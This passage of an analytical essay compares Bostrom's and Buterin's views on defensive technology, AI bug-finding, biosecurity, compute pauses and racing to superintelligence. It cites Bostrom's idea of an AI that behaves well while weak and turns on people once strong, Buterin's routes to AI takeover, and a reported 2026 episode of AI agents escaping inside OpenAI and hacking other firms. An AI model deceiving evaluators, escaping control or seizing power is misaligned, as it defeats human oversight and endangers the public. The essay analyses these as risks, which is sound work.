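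The number of flaws also changes, because new features and repairs can both add some. If the system has 100 flaws instead of 10, p = q = 0.99 gives the attacker a 63 percent chance, and p and q must both reach 0.999 before that chance falls back to about 9.5 percent. Real software may well have more than 10 flaws. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude searched 25 projects and found an average of about 20 issues in each.

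### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

In the illustration, the defender finds and fixes a flaw in one step, but in 2026 finding became much faster than fixing. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to open-source maintainers and tracks them in a public ledger.

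*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed flaws in September and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put the figures at 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported by November. The backlog had more than doubled, with only 15 more fixes. Some of the reports also took up maintainers' time without making anything safer. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

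However, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out a good deal of fixing by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco, which quietly repair the flaws they find in their own products. Later figures also look better. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. The 18,000 issues in the title were in Anthropic's own systems. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an internal issue may be much less serious than a flaw in public software. Still, it makes sense that a company with plenty of staff and full control of its code can fix flaws faster than the maintainers of a small open-source project.

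Attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. But those 442 are only about 0.5 percent of all flaws cataloged in 2026, so they are weak evidence about attacks in general.

Defenders can use mathematical proof to avoid hunting for flaws one at a time. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that AI might help people write code and prove that it has certain properties. In the illustration, a proof removes a whole class of flaws from the count, however good the attacker is. But each proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may verify all their software this way, but they don't expect most companies to do so, since most rely heavily on old software.

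Meanwhile, developers keep writing unverified software. In November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Many of those flaws still had no fix.

The 2026 figures are consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result but don't show where the turning point is. They suggest it comes at different times for different defenders. The same bug-finding AI may already favor defense at a large technology company while still favoring offense at a hospital that runs old software.

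### Biology, where nobody can patch the target

Better bug finders can eventually help defenders because people can change software almost at will. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that people can't change the human body that way. If an attacker finds a weakness in it, defenders have to work indirectly, for instance by training the immune system with a vaccine.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. An engineered pathogen keeps copying itself during the long time it takes to develop a cure, and many viruses still have no cure. AI could also guide people with little training through the design of a pathogen. Some advanced models without safeguards against this use already outperform experts on many virology tests. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar advantage for attackers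 against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave software unpatched for years because they can't interrupt service. The paper concludes that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favors defense, but not if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe.

Their biological argument works best against defenses that people design after encountering the pathogen. The best reply is to build defenses that work against unknown pathogens. The main example is cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light, which Wiblin himself raised as a weakness in his argument.

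Clean air helps less against more contagious diseases. An epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect three people, other measures have to prevent 67 percent of infections. Buterin's rough guess is that clean air would halve the number of people each case infects. That would lower it to 1.5, and other measures would have to prevent only 33 percent. For the plague he imagined, in which each case infects 18 others, the same halving would lower the share they have to prevent only from 94 percent to 89 percent.

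In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin describes a future outbreak that ends because 60 percent of people wear masks when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. Even if those people never caught or passed on the virus, the outbreak would end only if air filters and other measures had already brought the number of new infections per case below 2.5. That is plausible for a virus like the original strain of Covid, but much less so for a pathogen designed to spread.

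Buterin therefore also wants early detection and a way to make a vaccine within days of identifying a virus. He acknowledges that both become much harder if the attacker makes a new pathogen. Wastewater detectors that already recognize the Covid virus would have a good chance of catching a modified version, but an unfamiliar pathogen could escape them.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have the better case about cures and vaccines, at least until people can make them much faster. Air cleaning is an exception, but only for airborne diseases and only if people install the equipment before an outbreak. It also does fairly well on Nielsen's test. An attacker could use filters, like vaccines, to protect their own side, but filters are simple and common enough that the attacker would have difficulty keeping them from everyone else.

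## Where the two differ: restraint, surveillance and superintelligence

Bostrom and Buterin would both fund cleaner air, but they disagree about measures that lower the risk of catastrophe by giving somebody more control over other people.

### Surveillance and encryption

In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, alongside information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence. He reasoned that surveillance makes necessary regulation easier to enforce. This follows naturally from DTD, because if a single breach can defeat a ban, inspectors have to catch every breach.

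He took the idea much further in his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, where he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and no defense would protect the cities. Civilization could survive only by stopping those people beforehand. Bostrom names two capacities it would need. With *preventive policing*, a state could watch its population closely enough to intercept almost anyone preparing a mass killing. With *global governance*, the world could restrain states that each gain from doing something ruinous for everyone, such as striking first, and could deal with a state that refuses to police its own territory.

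The "freedom tag" that Buterin quotes is Bostrom's illustration of such policing. The tag's cameras and microphones record the wearer, software interprets the recordings, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. Bostrom treats the protection it offers as one consideration to weigh against the danger of tyranny, and he does not recommend building it now. In 2002 he had listed a repressive world regime among the existential risks. Both men fear permanent totalitarian control, but Buterin thinks such a system is more likely to lead to it than Bostrom does.

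Buterin regards central control as a spectrum and thinks even its milder forms do harm. One example is food and vaccine development, where closed-source norms protect resistance to public scrutiny. He also blames compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid for a political backlash that may last for decades. Surveillance that could stop every terrorist could also stop every opposition movement, and then there might be nobody left to correct the system if its operators abused it.

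Buterin's and Bostrom's tests can give different answers about encryption. It clearly meets both of Buterin's criteria, since it protects people from thieves and spies without making them depend on a central authority. Whether Bostrom's principle favors it depends on what weapons exist and who can make them. Encryption lowers risk when it keeps a hacker from stealing the design of a pathogen, and raises risk when it hides the messages of someone who is building one. If only large laboratories can make such weapons, protecting the designs probably matters more, because inspectors can watch the laboratories without reading everyone's messages. The risk from hidden messages could matter more if anyone can make the weapons at home.

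Some cryptographic methods reduce this conflict. In Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042, thousands of air sensors share their readings in a way that limits what anyone can learn about the people nearby, so health officials can track the virus without tracking individuals. Bostrom suggested something similar in 2019, writing that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties and reveal only the information needed for a particular purpose. Such a system would still be surveillance and would still need trustworthy parties, but it is much closer to Buterin's values than the freedom tag is.

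### Whose lead counts as safe

Bostrom makes an exception for responsible countries because he thinks their advances increase their technological superiority over potential enemies. But the people who decide which countries are responsible will usually live in a country they judge to be responsible.

Buterin doubts that any country deserves the exception. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, because their record in biological research shows that they take frightening risks and make mistakes. A government that regulates AI will also, by default, exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He therefore opposes a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to limit its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the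 dangers of a race with those of centralization, and prefers limits that apply equally to everyone.

This disagreement became practical with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) compare the model's hacking ability to a nation state's and describe Glasswing as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

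The project fits differential technological development well. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but giving defenders a head start makes it more protective. Bostrom similarly wanted defenses against nanotechnology to come before its offensive uses.

Giving selected defenders a head start with the model fits decentralization badly, because one company chooses who receives protection first. A hospital outside the program benefits only when a supplier in the program, or a maintainer who has been told of a flaw, fixes software the hospital uses. Releasing the model to everyone at once would avoid this favoritism but would give attackers access on the same day. Buterin's defense criterion favors the head start and his decentralization criterion favors open access, and d/acc has no rule for ranking them. A short head start with published conditions for joining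 would satisfy both criteria better than an indefinite one.

### How Buterin came to include slowing

Bostrom's principle calls for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up beneficial ones, but d/acc initially focused almost entirely on the latter. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that his original essay offered no specific way to "slow down the bad", only "vague appeals" against building risky forms of superintelligence.

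The 2023 essay reported some evidence that people would accept a delay. Nine polls asked whether respondents would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by a decade or monopolized by a single group, such as a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small, though Buterin thought the consistency of the results partly made up for that. A more serious weakness is that the polls left out what enforcing a delay would require. A ten-year worldwide delay might need a very powerful authority, which many respondents presumably wanted to avoid.

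Buterin took up restraint seriously in his January 2025 follow-up, after AI safety researchers made the objection he found most compelling. They argued that there is time to build good defenses if strong AI is fifty years away, but that if AI reaches human level in three years and becomes superintelligent three years later, the defenses won't be ready unless someone also slows AI down.

Buterin still distrusted detailed regulation, because it tends to fit only the technology of the moment. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million, far below the threshold.

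Buterin's first proposal was legal liability, which doesn't depend on how developers build a model. He thought liability for users had the best incentives, since users decide what an AI does and would demand products that stay under their control. But some users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he was also willing to extend liability to developers and to companies that run models as a service. His most distinctive suggestion was to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory or data center would then have a financial reason to improve its security before an attack.

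Liability works better for moderate disasters than for extreme ones, because a court can make a company pay for a power cut, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Buterin also concedes that militaries are largely beyond the reach of liability. The threat of lawsuits over smaller disasters may still lead people to install defenses that also help against worse ones.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices, so laptops would still work and the cut would not be total. The industrial hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military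 ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies couldn't shut down only one country's data centers.

Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign. That helps in an emergency but makes false alarms more likely, which is the unilateralist's curse again, applied to stopping. If each body had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful pause that year would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would lower it to about 0.7 percent, but a justified pause would then need two bodies to recognize the danger.

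Governments would also have to agree on the scheme well before the emergency, because older hardware without the chip would keep running. Coinlive quoted a critic who called the proposal naive without military enforcement. Buterin replied that the task was daunting, but that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult to some extent.

Buterin presents both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because he estimates that a laptop can probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He values the pause because people could use the time to build defenses, and he thinks a year of wartime effort can easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. This is very close to Bostrom's willingness in 2002 to restrict nanotechnology until countermeasures were ready. Buterin now accepts both halves of DTD, at least for AI, but he wants the restraint to bind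 everyone equally.

### When and how to build superintelligence

Bostrom knew in 2002 that superintelligence was dangerous, but he wanted it early. He thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually, and that an early superintelligence could reduce other risks. It could advise people on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first destructive robots and an adequate defense. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

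By 2014 Bostrom had become more cautious about developing superintelligence quickly. In *Superintelligence* he still preferred it to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he argued that a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to control it. The two preferences are compatible if people delay nanotechnology as well.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom again gives weight to the harm of waiting. He considers the interests of people alive now, most of whom will die of aging or disease unless medicine improves radically. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of his assumptions, people should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, even if the chance of catastrophe is high. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His conclusion about timing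 depends heavily on setting aside future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but comparatively little from a delay.

Buterin cares more about what form superintelligence takes than when it arrives. He would begin with AI that works as a tool rather than as an independent agent. People would then connect with it more and more closely, through virtual reality, devices that read muscle signals and eventually brain-computer interfaces, until the superintelligence was a close combination of humans and machines. He wants people to keep shaping their own future, which they might not do even under a benevolent AI that made every important decision for them.

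Bostrom also favored augmenting human intelligence in 2002, and thought it might be important to reach superintelligence by "uploading", which means copying a human mind into a computer. He was more skeptical of brain implants in 2014, since surgery is risky and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body. Competition is another problem for Buterin's path, because companies and armies will be tempted to remove the human if an AI works faster without waiting for one. The merger therefore probably needs some restraint on independent AI to succeed.

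Superintelligence also raises doubts about relying on defense at all. Defenders usually learn from successful attacks, but, as Bostrom warned in 2002, an existential disaster leaves no chance to try again. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and turn against people only when it is strong enough to win. Good behavior in earlier tests would then be poor evidence of safety.

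Buterin's best answer is that an AI needs some practical way to take over, and that people can strengthen defenses against each one beforehand. He pairs hacking with cyber defense, an engineered plague with biological defense, and manipulation with information defense. Defenders can practice against human hackers, natural epidemics and ordinary propaganda. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a detailed scenario of rapid AI takeover, he added that the leading AI in the scenario improves enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, when in reality defenders would be using advanced AI too.

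This is a good reason to think a takeover would be harder than it first seems, but it doesn't guarantee that one would fail. The defenses have to block every route, including any that nobody has thought of, and the attacker may be much more capable than the defenders' own AI. Practice against human attackers may not prepare the defenders for that. Buterin's pause would help by reducing the computing power available to the attacker, but only if people notice the danger in time.

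The events of 2026 offer him partial support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. People survived these failures and could learn from them, so at least some warnings came before a fatal attempt. But defenders can't learn from failures that a company keeps secret, and OpenAI acknowledged only part of what had happened, and not until the end of July. In August, outsiders learned that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

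### The dispute with Scott Alexander

In autumn 2026, Buterin had to apply these views to the question of whether a comparatively careful AI company should race ahead of the others. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and influential blogger, had written an essay against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which asks employees who believe their company is recklessly building world-ending technology to quit immediately and warn governments and the press. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. He objects to campaigners who promote SURA primarily or exclusively.

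Alexander wanted to preserve a fallback he called Plan C. The companies most concerned with safety would build as large a lead as possible, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would use the lead to make one system safe and release it right before less careful rivals caught up. Like Bostrom's 2026 advice, the plan calls for a late pause, though Bostrom's argument about timing doesn't by itself justify a race between companies.

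Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, uses one of Alexander's own ideas against him. Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that a race for AI supremacy is the opposite, because every competitor can believe it is the good one and accelerate for that reason. In practice, he sees little difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the race. His objection matches d/acc's aim of safety that doesn't depend on who is in charge.

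He also doubts that the plan would work. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that the plan assumes people can align a powerful system and that the leader can stay in control under intense pressure. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might start to see the others' progress as a threat.

Racing also changes how much time everyone has to prepare. Suppose a careful company would build dangerous AI in 24 months and its rival in 30. If a race shortens these times to 18 and 27 months, the careful company has nine months to study its system before the rival catches up, instead of six. But the rest of the world has six months less to prepare for the first dangerous system. Plan C is attractive if safety research requires access to that system, but much less so if safety depends on giving hospitals, software maintainers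 and governments time to improve their defenses.

Buterin's alternative is to spread defensive AI widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also wants public access to models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He thinks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can reduce the lead of companies with closed models and give more people defensive tools. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's parameters among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control them all.

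Open weights and the sandbox can't both apply to the same model, since open weights let anyone have a complete copy and the sandbox tries to prevent that. They suit different beliefs about the danger. Buterin says in the last part of his essay what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence is coming and that open weights are dangerous. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the sandbox is much easier to reconcile with DTD than open weights are, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

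He also objects that the leading companies' plans to share the wealth from AI focus on their own countries and give most foreigners no enforceable claim. Bostrom had proposed a partial remedy in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which was to let people around the world buy shares in the company developing human-level AI. Shareholders would have a legal claim to the profits, but people too poor to invest would not.

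Alexander replied within days. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but denies that this would oblige the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

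Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. He imagines a militia in Mexico that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward. A government that had just stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the militia too. If a careful AI company could also lose control of its system, the militia is a closer comparison than Ukraine, because a Ukrainian victory doesn't carry a similar risk of destroying Ukraine.

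Whether quitting reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose the careful company has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival has a 40 percent chance, and only the first to finish matters. If the careful company's staff quit, their protest has some chance q of leading to a general halt, which for simplicity carries no risk. Otherwise the rival builds the AI. The risk after quitting is (1 − q) × 40 percent, which is below 20 percent only if q is more than one half. Few people would expect a walkout to be that persuasive, so this example supports Alexander's position. If the careful company's own risk is 35 percent, however, quitting is better once q exceeds 12.5 percent. Pace's final analogy is about a company whose staff are only "slightly smarter about safety" than the competition.
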